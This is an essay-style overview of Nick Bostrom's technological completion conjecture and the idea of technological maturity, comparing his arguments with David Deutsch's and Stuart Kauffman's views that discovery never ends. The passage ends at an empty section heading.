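# Technological maturity and the technological completion conjecture

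## What the conjecture says and what technological maturity means

Philosophers, physicists and economists disagree about whether technology has an end point. People have always accumulated tools and methods, too slowly to notice for most of human existence and very fast since the Industrial Revolution. Inventors might one day run out of important things to invent, or they might never run out. They might also stop with a great deal still undone, because the remaining inventions are too hard or because nobody is left to work on them.

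The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), an essay he first circulated as a draft in 2007. Roughly, the conjecture is that if people keep doing research, they will eventually gain every important ability that technology could give them. He calls a civilization that has come close to that limit "technologically mature". Other writers use both terms more loosely.

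### The wording

Bostrom conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will gain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He presents this as a bolder version of the idea that, if development continues on a broad front, people can expect to gain *most* of the important capabilities in the long run. He allows that a reader might find the general thrust plausible but doubt that the conjecture is strictly true and want to look for exceptions.

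Bostrom defines technology broadly, as "the sum total of instrumentally useful culturally-transmissible information". This includes language, machine guns, sorting algorithms, double-entry bookkeeping and Robert's Rules of Order (a manual for running meetings). Strictly speaking, a tractor is physical capital, and the technology is the information people need to make tractors. If technological development ended, people would stop adding to their useful information but could go on building tractors indefinitely.

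A *possible* technology is one consistent with physical laws and material constraints. This does not require that anyone could ever work out how to build it, so the conjecture is not true by definition. Bostrom names two ways it could be false. Some capability might depend on a technology so difficult that even an indefinitely long effort would not produce it. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research continues in other areas.

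Bostrom does not define *basic capability*, but he fairly clearly uses it to mean something people can do, which several unrelated technologies may provide. For example, medicine might let people live for a thousand years by controlling the biochemistry of ageing. He notes that someone who kept the mortality rate of a 20-year-old would have a life expectancy of about that length. Engineers might instead provide this ability by copying a person's mind onto a computer, if the copy would still be the same person. If engineers succeeded and doctors never did, that would not refute the conjecture, because it does not claim that people will develop every possible technology.

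This is also why Bostrom thinks that short-term research priorities affect only the order and the timing of what people gain. He pictures the space of capabilities as a box and research effort as sand. How one pours the sand decides where the piles rise first, but anyone who keeps pouring eventually fills the box. (He specifies that the box is large but finite. Much of the disagreement about the end of technology is about whether he is entitled to that.)

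*Important* is the loosest word in the conjecture. It excludes trivial capabilities, so a civilization that never learned to make one particular shade of purple glaze would not be a counterexample. Bostrom gives no test for importance. Elsewhere in the essay he lists features of the human condition that he regards as fundamental, such as whether people colonize the galaxy and whether machine intelligence surpasses biological intelligence, but he grants that reasonable people can disagree about what belongs on such a list. A defender of the conjecture could therefore unfairly dismiss an awkward exception as unimportant, and the only real protection against this is to agree in advance on some of the capabilities that matter.

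Bostrom does not define *effectively cease* either. Extinction obviously qualifies, and "effectively" presumably covers a civilization that still does a little research but has for practical purposes stopped. A civilization that gives up is a harder case. Suppose that researchers work on some capability for ten thousand years without success and turn to other things, and that this happens in field after field until hardly anyone does research. Read strictly, the conjecture would not be refuted, because it only covers what happens if efforts do not cease, and here they did. One might still conclude that it was false, since the remaining capabilities proved too difficult. Someone who expects technology to stall can accept the conjecture and deny its "if" clause, as Bostrom points out.

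The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, finds a related ambiguity in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, a later claim about dangerous inventions that opens with the condition that "technological development continues". He also objects that Bostrom treats development as an essentially random process when people could direct it at the source. His criticism applies to the completion conjecture too. If people permanently banned one branch of research and pursued all the others, development would have continued by any ordinary standard, but they might never gain some important capability. That would make the conjecture false in the second way Bostrom describes, unless research continued despite the ban or another branch led to the same capability.

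### Having a capability and using it

Bostrom states that a civilization may obtain a capability and use it in many ways, or not at all. How people use their capabilities depends on laws, culture, individual choices, luck and the order in which they gain those capabilities. He avoids the word "progress" and writes of "technological development" because greater capability need not make anything better.

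He does not set a date either. *How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*, a discussion post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, considers how long "eventually" usually is and invites readers to list things that people could profitably have developed much earlier. Small paper lanterns apparently flew on hot air before 200 AD, while the first manned balloon flew in 1783. Craftsmen in the ancient Americas made toys with wheels, but people there seem not to have used wheels for serious transport until much later. The poster had not checked these examples, and the state of the roads may explain the second. Still, the conjecture is compatible with delays like these, even one of fifteen centuries, which makes it very hard to refute by observation.

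### Technological maturity

The definition of technological maturity comes from Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. A civilization is mature when its capabilities give it "economic productivity and control over nature" at a level "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". When he restates the definition, he adds that he means feasible eventually, if no catastrophe prevents it. He says a mature civilization could presumably, for example, colonize space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build superintelligent minds.

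According to a footnote, a civilization can be mature without having deployed or even developed all of these technologies, so long as it could easily and quickly do so if it chose. A machine civilization intelligent enough to invent them rapidly would already count. The definition could also cover one of Bostrom's examples of a future gone wrong, in which a small population scrapes by in a wrecked ecosystem with great technological powers available but unused.

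A civilization could reach technological maturity even if the completion conjecture is false. The conjecture covers all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, whereas maturity requires only coming close to the maximum that people could feasibly achieve. If physics permitted an important capability that would forever be too hard to reach, the conjecture would be false, but a civilization could still be mature because that capability would not be part of the feasible maximum.

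Whether a civilization counts as mature therefore depends heavily on the word "feasibly". If technology stops well below what physics would permit because further progress is too difficult, one could say that the civilization is mature and that the limit was lower than people had hoped. If it stops because of a ban or a loss of interest, the civilization has stalled below its limit, and the remedies are different. The two cases might look much the same to people living through them for a long time.

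Bostrom's later use of the term goes beyond his definition. On his page for the 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, he states that "at technological maturity, human nature becomes entirely malleable". This is a prediction about what technology could ultimately make possible, and it does not follow from the definition.

### A stronger claim in circulation

Many readers meet a considerably stronger version of the conjecture than Bostrom's. The wiki entry *Technological completion conjecture* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as the claim that people will one day have "all technological capabilities allowed by the laws of physics", so long as research does not cease.

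The editors' paraphrase omits "important" and "basic", so it also covers minor capabilities such as the purple glaze. If physics permits endlessly many distinct tasks, such as computing the answer to each of infinitely many mathematical problems, then no civilization will ever have done them all, and the paraphrase is false. Bostrom's version might still be true, because the important basic capabilities could be few.

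The paraphrase also replaces "physical laws and material constraints" with the laws of physics alone. Physics may permit a machine that needs more matter than a civilization could ever collect. This is a real possibility, because the accelerating expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can travel to collect matter. Bostrom can exclude such machines as impossible in his sense, but someone who defends the paraphrase has to explain how people will get the matter. An objection that refutes the paraphrase may therefore not refute the original, so it is worth checking which one a critic is addressing.

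### Four things that might have a ceiling

The word "ceiling" causes a similar confusion. People who argue about whether there is one may be thinking of the discovery of basic laws of nature, or of growth in knowledge, capabilities or total output, and any of these could end while others continued.

Discovering the last basic law of physics would not by itself finish engineering, because most inventions are new arrangements of things whose laws people already know. For example, sorting algorithms are technology in Bostrom's sense, and programmers have improved them without new physics.

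Bostrom counts only the instrumentally useful part of knowledge as technology. A civilization with nothing important left to invent could therefore keep cataloguing stars, proving theorems and debating its own history without gaining any new capabilities. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams on the "potentially endless quests for scientific knowledge and philosophical understanding." These quests could be endless even if Bostrom is right about technology.

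The conjecture and the definition of maturity both concern capabilities, which need not all reach their limits at the same time. Magnus Vinding, in *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, suggests that humanity could reach end-state technology in information processing within perhaps 250 years, if current growth rates persist and the present understanding of the relevant physics is largely correct. Those are big assumptions. Even if they hold, medicine or space travel might still be able to improve after computing power reaches its limit.

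A technologically mature civilization can still increase its total output enormously by acquiring more resources, because the definition of maturity refers to economic *productivity*, or how much a civilization can make out of what it has. On Bostrom's account, a newly mature civilization starts with a single planet and perhaps some nearby parts of its solar system. Because no one can colonize space faster than light, it needs billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually attain. By then its engineers would have had nothing important to invent for billions of years, but its resource base could still grow a hundredfold. A shorter encyclopedia entry by Bostrom, also from 2009 and also titled *The Future of Humanity*, describes such a future as a sphere of technological structure, perhaps made of some optimal material for computing, that expands from Earth in all directions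 at a good fraction of the speed of light. The sphere could keep growing without any change in what it is made of.

A technologically mature civilization might not even have to expand to increase its output. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, so Bostrom suggests that a civilization could save its free energy until the universe is older and colder and then get more computation out of it. This would require no new inventions or matter. Because economic growth could continue after capabilities reach a ceiling, a forecast of endless growth is not evidence against such a ceiling, and the ceiling is not a guide to when growth would end.

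### Why the question matters

If the conjecture is true, forecasters can say something about which capabilities people will have in the far future without knowing when or how they will get them. The definition of existential risk also depends on whether the conjecture is true. Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes by their relation to maturity, and one class is "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never becomes mature. If capabilities have no maximum, no civilization can come close to one, so every surviving civilization would be stagnant by definition, however fast it was advancing. That class at least would need a new definition. For technology policy, the conjecture implies that governments can change the order and timing of inventions more easily than which inventions are eventually made. Ćirković wants researchers to map the space of possible technologies in advance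 so that people can find the dangerous ones before building them, which is more manageable if the space of important technologies is bounded.

There are three main positions on the conjecture. Bostrom holds that technology has a limit and that a civilization that keeps developing it will reach that limit. Others hold that discovery never ends, so technology can never be complete. A third group accepts that physics sets limits but expects technology to stop short of them.

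## The view that technology has a ceiling and will reach it

Bostrom's case requires that continued research will eventually reach every important capability, including the ones people neglect, and that research will continue. He argues for both claims in the 2009 essay and returns to the second in 2013.

### Why neglected capabilities would arrive anyway

In the image of the box, sand runs downhill from wherever people pour it and fills the empty corners. Research may not work this way, so Bostrom gives two reasons why a capability that nobody is working on might still arrive. People may reach it indirectly, through a technology they developed for something else, or better instruments and general understanding may make it so easy to develop that even a tiny effort succeeds. For example, a project that would use up a country's research budget today might be a student's summer work in five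 hundred years.

One of the two ways Bostrom admits the conjecture could fail is that people never develop some technology they could have developed. Falling costs are a good answer to this, because if every possible technology keeps getting cheaper as knowledge grows elsewhere, somebody will eventually develop it. But research in other fields may not make a particular capability cheaper, and a tiny effort succeeds only if nobody stops the person making it. Bostrom also allows that history may contain "important bifurcation points", after which people end up with quite different kinds of technological system. To keep the conjecture, he has to assume that these systems would provide the same basic capabilities. That seems reasonable for transport or energy but is harder to judge for capabilities nobody has thought of yet.

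The image of the box does not rule out the other danger, that a technology could be possible but always too difficult to develop. Such a technology would be like a sealed compartment in the box, which no amount of sand could fill.

Bostrom also assumes, without arguing for it, that the number of important capabilities is finite. If it is infinite, research could continue forever without obtaining them all. Whether it is infinite depends partly on whether endless mathematics brings endless new abilities. Even if the number is finite, a civilization might not obtain every capability, because it can collect only so much matter and energy and so can do only so much research. If each new capability takes much more research than the last, the civilization could exhaust its resources with many capabilities still undeveloped.

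Someone could reply that only a few hundred capabilities are important, but the conjecture would then depend mostly on the word "important", which Bostrom does not define precisely.

### Could technology stop at a plateau?

Bostrom's arguments that technology will not stall are more detailed, but they concern a fairly low plateau. He asks whether technology could level off before a "posthuman condition", which he defines as at least one of the following: a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, a large share of people with cognitive abilities far above the current human maximum, near-complete control over what most people see and hear, the near-disappearance of psychological suffering, or any change comparable to these.

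Since one item is enough, a civilization whose members live for six hundred years has reached this condition even if it never colonizes another star system. Bostrom's arguments could all succeed even if technology stopped halfway between that civilization's level and the ceiling.

Bostrom quickly dismisses the idea that technology will stop advancing at its present level. That would mean humanity had reached its final condition in the middle of exceptionally fast change, and it would break several long trends. Writing in 2007, he calculated that the world would be seven times richer by 2050 if its economy kept growing as it had in the previous half-century. He takes a halt at a somewhat higher level more seriously, and considers whether physical law, the difficulty of further advances or a deliberate decision could explain it.

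In "The Future of Humanity", Nick Bostrom writes that physical law appears to permit posthuman forms of life, and he sees no fundamental obstacle to the technologies that would bring them about. The writers he cites, such as Eric Drexler and Ray Kurzweil, are enthusiasts, and he grants that there is no consensus on whether Drexler's molecular manufacturing is feasible. But a condition counts as posthuman if it has any one of the features he lists, and it would be surprising if physics ruled out, say, a life expectancy of 500 years.

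Difficulty is a better explanation for a ceiling. Bostrom replies that if a goal is hard only because it takes many steps, people will eventually reach it, though it will take a long time. He gives the example of copying a mind onto a computer. Microscopes would scan slices of a preserved brain, software would reconstruct the network of neurons from the images, and a powerful computer would simulate the network. Better scans and more computing power would reduce the neuroscience needed, so progress on one step could make up for weakness in another.

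Dividing a task into a thousand steps helps only if every step is feasible, which is what a sceptic doubts. Bostrom asks such sceptics whether they doubt that a technology will ever exist or only that it will exist soon, and whether they would still doubt it given 200 or 10,000 years. The question is fair, since many people who say "never" probably mean "not in my lifetime", but it also allows a defender of the conjecture to always ask for more time.

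Bostrom accepts that there would be a real barrier if every route to a technology required an enormously complex system that tolerated no errors, and that engineers could neither build by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that attempts to make complex systems safer often backfire, because the safety mechanisms add complexity and create new ways to fail. For example, hiring more guards for a site raises the chance that attackers can recruit one of them. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has argued that software development has run into a complexity barrier.

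Bostrom calls these arguments problematic without explaining why. He instead replies that such barriers would have to block *all* the technologies that could lead to a posthuman condition, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, which he finds unlikely.

The chance that every field is blocked depends on whether the barriers are independent. If each of three fields had a 50% chance of being blocked for its own separate reasons, the chance that all three were blocked would be 12.5%. If the only possible barrier were one shared by all three, the chance would be 50%. Bostrom considers a possible shared cause drawn from the work of Joseph Tainter, a scholar of societal collapse, who argues that societies solve their problems by adding bureaucracy, infrastructure and armies until the returns on further complexity become unfavourable. Bostrom objects that Tainter's account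 explains collapse better than stagnation, and that it is unclear whether the necessary technologies would require much more complex societies than today's.

The reply about multiple routes is also much weaker as a defense of the completion conjecture than as an argument against a low plateau. Barriers would have to block every route to a posthuman condition to prevent one, but the conjecture is false if they block every route to a single important capability. It could therefore easily be false even if technology advances far beyond today's level.

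### Giving up on purpose

People might also decide to stop developing technology. Bostrom thinks that anyone who predicts this must explain how enough people would come to oppose further development, how they would impose their decision on every country and underground movement, and how the decision would survive for tens of thousands of years. The explanation also cannot rely on methods that would themselves transform humanity. If a government enforced the ban with mind control or total surveillance, the result might already be posthuman.

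Governments have sometimes slowed or abandoned technologies. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that people can do a great deal when enough of them understand a threat. Bostrom can accept this, because a fifty-year ban is just a delay on his timescale.

His last condition is weaker than it looks, because total surveillance might change life enough to count as posthuman under his admittedly vague definition and still freeze technology far below the ceiling. Bostrom takes this possibility more seriously in the 2013 paper, where he suggests that a stable global regime could block technological change, and that ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation might make it impossible to overthrow. This would not make the conjecture false, since the conjecture applies only if research does not effectively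 cease. But it is a stronger reason than complexity barriers to doubt that humanity will reach technological maturity, because a single government that gained enough power could stop progress even if no technology were too hard to develop.

### Endless collapse and recovery

Humanity could also stay below the ceiling if its civilization repeatedly collapsed and recovered. Bostrom thinks this would need an oddly well-balanced cause, strong enough to bring down global civilization every time but too weak to kill everyone. The cause would also have to recur despite different starting conditions and whatever each civilization learned from the last one's failure. Historical collapses are poor evidence for such a cause because they were all local, and other societies carried on.

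A long series of cycles is also improbable. Suppose each cycle has a fixed chance *p* of being the last, because civilization either breaks through to a higher level or dies out. The chance that the pattern lasts for *n* cycles is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the chance of a thousand cycles is about 1 in 23,000.

Bostrom notes an exception: the chance of a break might fall towards zero quickly enough for the pattern to last. If it started at 10% and halved with every cycle, the pattern would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever. It is hard to see why this would happen to civilizations that keep collapsing, but much easier to imagine it for a regime that gets better at suppressing dissent as it ages. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to plateaus, though he grants that they might have "a bit more staying power". I think he understates the difference.

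The calculation makes it unlikely that humanity will stay at an intermediate level for a very long time, but it does not show whether the pattern would end in extinction or technological maturity.

### Changing the order of inventions

The technological completion conjecture is only that people will eventually gain a given capability. It does not imply that trying to control a technology is pointless, though people sometimes infer this. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a policymaker who wants to cut funding for a field because of its long-term risks. Scientists protest that someone will develop the technology regardless, and that delaying it would make no difference. Bostrom rejects the claim about delay because he thinks it also matters "when it is developed, by whom, and in what context". *Differential technological development*, an online explainer that reproduces the passage,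 mistakenly calls the scientists' protest the technological completion conjecture.

He also points out that scientists almost never use this argument against an *increase* in their funding. Self-interest is one explanation. But suppose a technology gives a small benefit to the country that develops it and does a larger harm to everyone. If the harm will come whoever develops it, even a fairly altruistic country might decide to take the benefit. If each country reasons this way, together they make the harm more certain.

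Bostrom's alternative is differential technological development, which he first proposed in 2002. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* later recommended slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce it. For example, researchers should work on vaccines and sensors before anyone develops new biological weapons.

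His most striking application of the idea in 2002 was to argue for developing superintelligence early. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, whatever they did, and that a superintelligence could help them with the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. This argument depends on both technologies being unavoidable. If people could avoid superintelligence, they would have much less reason to hurry towards it. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objects that a superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, and doubts that many people would now regard building one as a safety measure.

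Others who think a technology is inevitable recommend delaying it, so inevitability alone does not settle whether to hurry or wait. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but should delay it until 2040 so that the world is ready. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, questions the case for delay. He accepts that AI raises problems nobody can currently solve, but separates those that people can rationally expect to solve from the rest.

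Nielsen's more general worry is that people often cannot tell which technologies are defensive. A missile shield protects a country from attack, but it might also make that country more willing to strike first. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Nielsen also thinks that Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly. A ban can be worth having even if some people get around it, just as locks on a house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar.

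Sandbrink and Hobbs (2025), in *Differential Technology Development*, avoid part of this problem by applying the idea to one risk at a time. They also include safer substitutes for dangerous technologies. Even so, someone has to know roughly where the dangerous technologies are before anyone builds them, which is why Ćirković wants a map.

A ceiling would also reduce the value of speeding up technology in general. The explainer quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who expects people in the distant future to live in a "saturated" world where progress has ended. If the world of 1800 had suddenly become the world of 1900, people in the nineteenth century would have lived much better, but in the long run the same things would have happened a hundred years earlier. On this view, reducing the chance of a permanent disaster matters far more than reaching the ceiling sooner. That conclusion is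 much weaker if technology has no ceiling, since a head start might then keep bringing benefits.

### What *Deep Utopia* does with the idea

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom mostly takes maturity for granted and asks what people would do once they had it. According to the encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom*, he describes technologies he considers physically possible and available at technological maturity. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that earlier utopias still had problems but handled them better, whereas Bostrom imagines a world with practically none. Machines there could do anything people might want to achieve, so he looks for other sources of purpose, such as games, rituals and the appreciation of art.

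Bostrom also considers whether life would become boring once no further growth was possible. He compares such a life to a kaleidoscope, which keeps making new patterns from fixed rules. He calls the end of growth "a state of stagnation", which is confusing because in his 2013 paper permanent stagnation means never reaching maturity. One reviewer is less optimistic about some of Bostrom's solutions, arguing that weightlifting, for example, would be much less exciting if a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you would lift.

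## The view that discovery never ends

Bostrom expects people to run out of important things to invent one day, but the physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks they never will. He opens his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) by asking whether progress must end, "either in catastrophe or in some sort of completion" (quoted in The Marginalian's review), and answers that it need not. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman reaches a similar view from the study of evolution. He thinks nobody can list in advance the uses of even a simple tool.

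### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch claims that any physical change people might want to bring about is either forbidden by a law of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. *Book Review: The Beginning of Infinity*, a summary on the discussion site GreaterWrong, reproduces his argument. If physics allowed some change but no technology could ever produce it, whatever people knew, that would be a testable regularity in nature. Deutsch holds that every regularity has an explanation, and that the explanation for this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one. A law would then forbid the change, which contradicts the assumption that physics allowed it.

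Deutsch's claim covers changes made "in a given time with given resources", so he does not say that people could build a machine needing more matter than they can collect. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he gives the example of a simple fusion reactor. He writes that physicists are confident no law forbids one, so people lack only the knowledge of how to build it.

Deutsch's claim depends heavily on the word *knowledge*. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an online essay, considers the complaint that the claim is a tautology: if we know how to solve a problem, then we know how to solve it. It replies that Deutsch is denying that there are barriers to knowledge, not promising that anyone will succeed. But his argument about regularities does not establish that there are no such barriers. For example, anyone who knows a safe's 100-digit code can open it in a minute, but nobody without the code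 has a realistic chance of guessing it. No law of nature forbids opening the safe, yet the knowledge may be out of reach. Deutsch could answer that people can drill through the door, much as Bostrom says that there are usually several routes to a capability. It is reasonable to expect that most safes can be opened another way, but this is not guaranteed.

Deutsch's argument therefore also requires that people can in principle understand whatever can be understood. He thinks explaining is a general ability, which a species either has or lacks, so he rejects the idea that some truths are beyond humans as trigonometry is beyond chimpanzees. He compares this ability to writing numbers. The ancient Greek system could not express numbers above a certain size, whereas ten digits are enough to write any whole number. Readers of the GreaterWrong summary object that brains, unlike idealized computers,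 have finite memory. People who expect technology to stall give such limits much more weight.

He thinks progress has no end because knowledge is always fallible. People guess at explanations, criticize them and keep the ones that survive. A good explanation accounts for what we observe and is hard to vary. Someone who says that eating a kilogram of grass cures colds could just as easily have said two kilograms, which suggests that the claim has no real explanation behind it. Even the best explanation may contain errors, so there is always something left to correct.

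Solutions also create new problems. Plentiful, tasty food relieves hunger but contributes to obesity, which is a better problem to have. The psychologist Steven Pinker, speaking with Deutsch in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, summarizes the position as a motto: problems are inevitable, problems are solvable, and solutions create new problems. Deutsch equates a state without problems with death. When Horgan asked him to describe his utopia in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he replied that he opposed utopianism and that people would be "never satisfied".

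This view does not make progress inevitable. Deutsch thinks that nearly all past societies stayed static by suppressing criticism, and that Athens and Florence were short-lived exceptions. The physicist Michael Berry (2011), in a review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, wonders how Deutsch would classify the medieval Islamic societies and earlier Indian cultures that made important discoveries centuries before Europeans did. Berry suggests that they may have lost their flair for innovation because they had too few scientists working together. If so, a society could stop discovering things without anyone suppressing criticism.

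### Where Deutsch and Bostrom part

Deutsch and Bostrom largely agree that people can do what physics permits if they keep looking for knowledge. Deutsch is more confident, since Bostrom admits that some possible technology might be too difficult for anyone ever to develop.

Bostrom and Deutsch disagree about whether the list of worthwhile achievements runs out. Bostrom treats it as large but finite. Deutsch thinks people's values and aims can keep improving indefinitely, so new knowledge gives them new things to want as well as new ways to get what they already wanted. For example, nobody in 1700 wanted protection against computer viruses. If this continues, the list will keep growing as people work through it.

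The completion conjecture could still be true if the list of important capabilities were endless. People might eventually gain each capability without ever having them all, just as someone who counts forever will reach every whole number but never finish. Bostrom's wording leaves unclear whether he means that people will eventually gain each capability or that they will at some point have them all, though his image of a filled box suggests the second.

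Technological maturity requires coming close to a maximum, so it may be impossible if discoveries never end. That depends on how much each discovery adds. The sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on rises forever without passing 1, and a civilization whose improvements shrank like this could be mature while still inventing things. To rule out maturity, Deutsch needs discoveries to keep making a substantial difference, which is a stronger claim than that they never stop.

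### The uses that nobody can list

Kauffman's argument, which does not depend on a theory of knowledge, uses the idea of the "adjacent possible", the things that are one step away from what already exists. The idea comes from chemistry. *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a definition of the chemical version as the molecules that do not yet exist but are one reaction away from those that do.

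Kauffman (2009), in *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind*, applies the idea of the adjacent possible to living things. Palaeontologists believe that the swim bladder, an organ that helps fish keep their depth, evolved from the lungs of lungfish after water got into a lung. The swim bladder was in the adjacent possible once there were lungfish, but not before there were multicelled organisms. On this view, each new thing puts further things within reach.

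Inventors also find new uses for what they already have. Kauffman tells a story, said to be true, about engineers trying to build the first tractor. They mounted a massive engine block on one chassis after another, and every chassis broke. Then one of them noticed that the block was big and rigid enough to serve as the chassis.

In *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021), Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli argue that no procedure could list all the uses of a thing in advance, and they apply this to technological as well as biological evolution. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a can of paint, wedge a door, or be tied to a stick to make a fishing spear, which can be rented out for 5% of the catch. They call the number of uses "indefinite" because it is no particular number and nobody could know it was infinite. They also argue that the uses have no natural order, unlike whole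 numbers, so nobody can go through them one by one, and that nobody can deduce one use from another. For example, knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight does not tell you that its corners will crack coconuts.

In that case, forecasters cannot assign probabilities, because they do not know the set of possible outcomes. Kauffman distinguishes this from ordinary unpredictability, as in billiards, where nobody can say where the balls will be after a hundred collisions but everyone knows they will be somewhere on the table. In evolution, he says, the set of possible outcomes itself changes.

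From this, Kauffman and Roli (2023), in *A third transition in science?*, draw the extreme conclusion that no mathematics based on set theory can describe how new uses emerge. They reason that two sets are identical only if they have the same members, and that nobody can establish this for collections that cannot be listed. They concede that they offer a conceptual demonstration, not a proof, and say that a formal proof would have to rely on the mathematics whose use they reject.

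The point about order is weak, because guests at a party have no natural order either, and the host can still write down their names. A better point is that many uses depend on things that do not exist yet. Nobody in 1265 could have used a screwdriver to short-circuit an electrical connection. This is a good reason to think that nobody can write the full list now, but it does not show that the list is endless, and Kauffman and Roli do not claim that it is. Their argument does make it hard for Bostrom to be sure that his box is finite.

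They also point out that the universe will never make most of the complex things it could make. There are about 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins that are 200 amino acids long. By their figures, if every particle in the universe had made a new one in every shortest physical unit of time since the beginning, the total would be only about 10¹⁴⁰. This matters less to Bostrom than it might seem, because a chemist who could make any protein on request would have the capability without making more than a few of them.

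### A test of Kauffman's claim

In *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, Palessandro (2026) examines whether people who know all of a system's microscopic states and laws could still be unable to state in advance which variables they will need to describe it. He treats a description as a way of grouping states that it does not distinguish. A system with four states allows 15 such groupings, and one with a hundred allows more than 10¹¹⁵. For any finite number of states, one could in principle list every grouping. If the system is also deterministic, it must eventually repeat itself, so one could run it until it did and record which variables had mattered. Strictly speaking, Kauffman's claim therefore fails for any finite deterministic system whose rules are known.

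This view can hold for infinite systems. No procedure can generate a list that covers all the groupings, although Palessandro warns that most of these have no physical meaning. He then builds a model in which one can list every variable that might matter, but which ones will matter depends on which computer programs eventually halt. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this in general. An observer will eventually see each variable that comes to matter do so, but has no general way to establish that a given variable never will.

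If people can only ever use a finite amount of matter and energy, Palessandro's result supports Bostrom in principle, but it helps him less in practice because a list with 10¹¹⁵ entries is unusable. Palessandro accepts that finite systems might still be impossible to describe in advance with any physically possible amount of computing power, and leaves that question for future work.

Kauffman still uses the distinction. In *Artificial intelligence*, Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026) apply it to systems that generate text and images. They accept that no one can fully predict the output of such systems, but say that actual creativity can also be "transformative and inventive".

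### What the open-ended view predicts

If Deutsch and Kauffman are right, technology will never reach a final state, though people living through a long lull could easily mistake it for one. *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (2026) describes similar lulls in simulations, where a population settles into a nearly stable regime until a more persistent configuration emerges and reorganizes it.

The view also predicts continuing surprise about *basic* capabilities. Bostrom can accept endless surprises about how people do things, but at maturity he expects no important new discoveries about what they can do. The two are easy to confuse. Berry retells a story of Deutsch's from the 1970s, when colour televisions used the rare element europium to produce red. A friend of Deutsch's argued that society would split into those who could afford europium and those who could not. Engineers later developed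 other displays, such as liquid crystals. Deutsch uses the story to distinguish prediction from "prophecy", which ignores knowledge that people have yet to create. The story is a good warning to forecasters, but the new screens gave people another way to do something they could already do, as Bostrom would expect. Better evidence for Deutsch would be an ability that nobody had previously thought of wanting.

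The views differ most sharply on safety. If technology has a ceiling, people might hope to reach a point at which they have dealt with all the dangers. If discovery never ends, there will always be new dangers, and people are safe only as long as they can keep solving problems. Deutsch writes that nearly all the civilizations that perished could have saved themselves with a little more knowledge, such as better farming or hygiene, and that greater caution about innovation would have saved very few. Bostrom worries about a level of technology at which civilization is almost certain to suffer devastation, for example because anyone with basic training in biology could kill millions. The forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* describes this hypothesis as a wet blanket over the values of Deutsch and other advocates of progress.

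Deutsch's historical argument is weaker than it looks. Past civilizations could not destroy humanity with their own inventions, so their failures are little evidence about inventions that could. He does take such dangers seriously, and told Horgan that his greatest worry was weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people with evil ideologies. But if discovery never ends, even a small fixed risk from each new generation of problems would almost certainly prove fatal eventually, as in Bostrom's argument about repeated collapse. People's ability to solve problems would therefore have to improve fast enough for the risk to fall towards zero. Deutsch gives reasons to think this is possible, but not that it will happen.

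In *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a recent post on an effective altruism forum, a writer who had considered AI humanity's greatest threat for about a decade credits Deutsch's work on knowledge and creativity with persuading them that the standard case for that view is mistaken.

### Is it faith?

In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, the science journalist John Horgan calls Deutsch's hope wishful thinking that has turned into delusion. He likes the book and considers Deutsch original, but believes science is running into cognitive, physical and economic limits. He argues that people evolved to reproduce, not to understand black holes. His main example is quantum mechanics, which physicists accept because it works, even though most cannot make sense of it.

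Deutsch replies that to suppose part of the world is beyond understanding is like explaining events by the whims of gods. This seems unfair to Horgan, who gives an evolutionary reason for such a limit. Deutsch answers better in the later interview, where he separates two kinds of optimism. One is the proposition that all evils come from a lack of knowledge and that people can gain this knowledge through reason and science. The other is his expectation that progress will continue. Horgan's charge of faith is more damaging to the expectation, since Deutsch at least argues for the proposition.

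Horgan's example is also weaker evidence for a limit on technology than for a limit on understanding. He notes that quantum theory gave people lasers and semiconductors. If engineers can build such things while physicists argue about what the theory means, capabilities might keep growing long after understanding stops advancing.

In a review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist Howard Barnum (2012) says he thinks fallibilism undermines some of Deutsch's own claims, particularly the confident ones about quantum theory. It also undermines his claim that progress is endless, because if even our best theories may be false, so may the theory that progress has no bound. Deutsch would probably welcome the criticism, since he wants people to question fallibilism too, but he then cannot treat endless progress as established.

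### Novelty without more power

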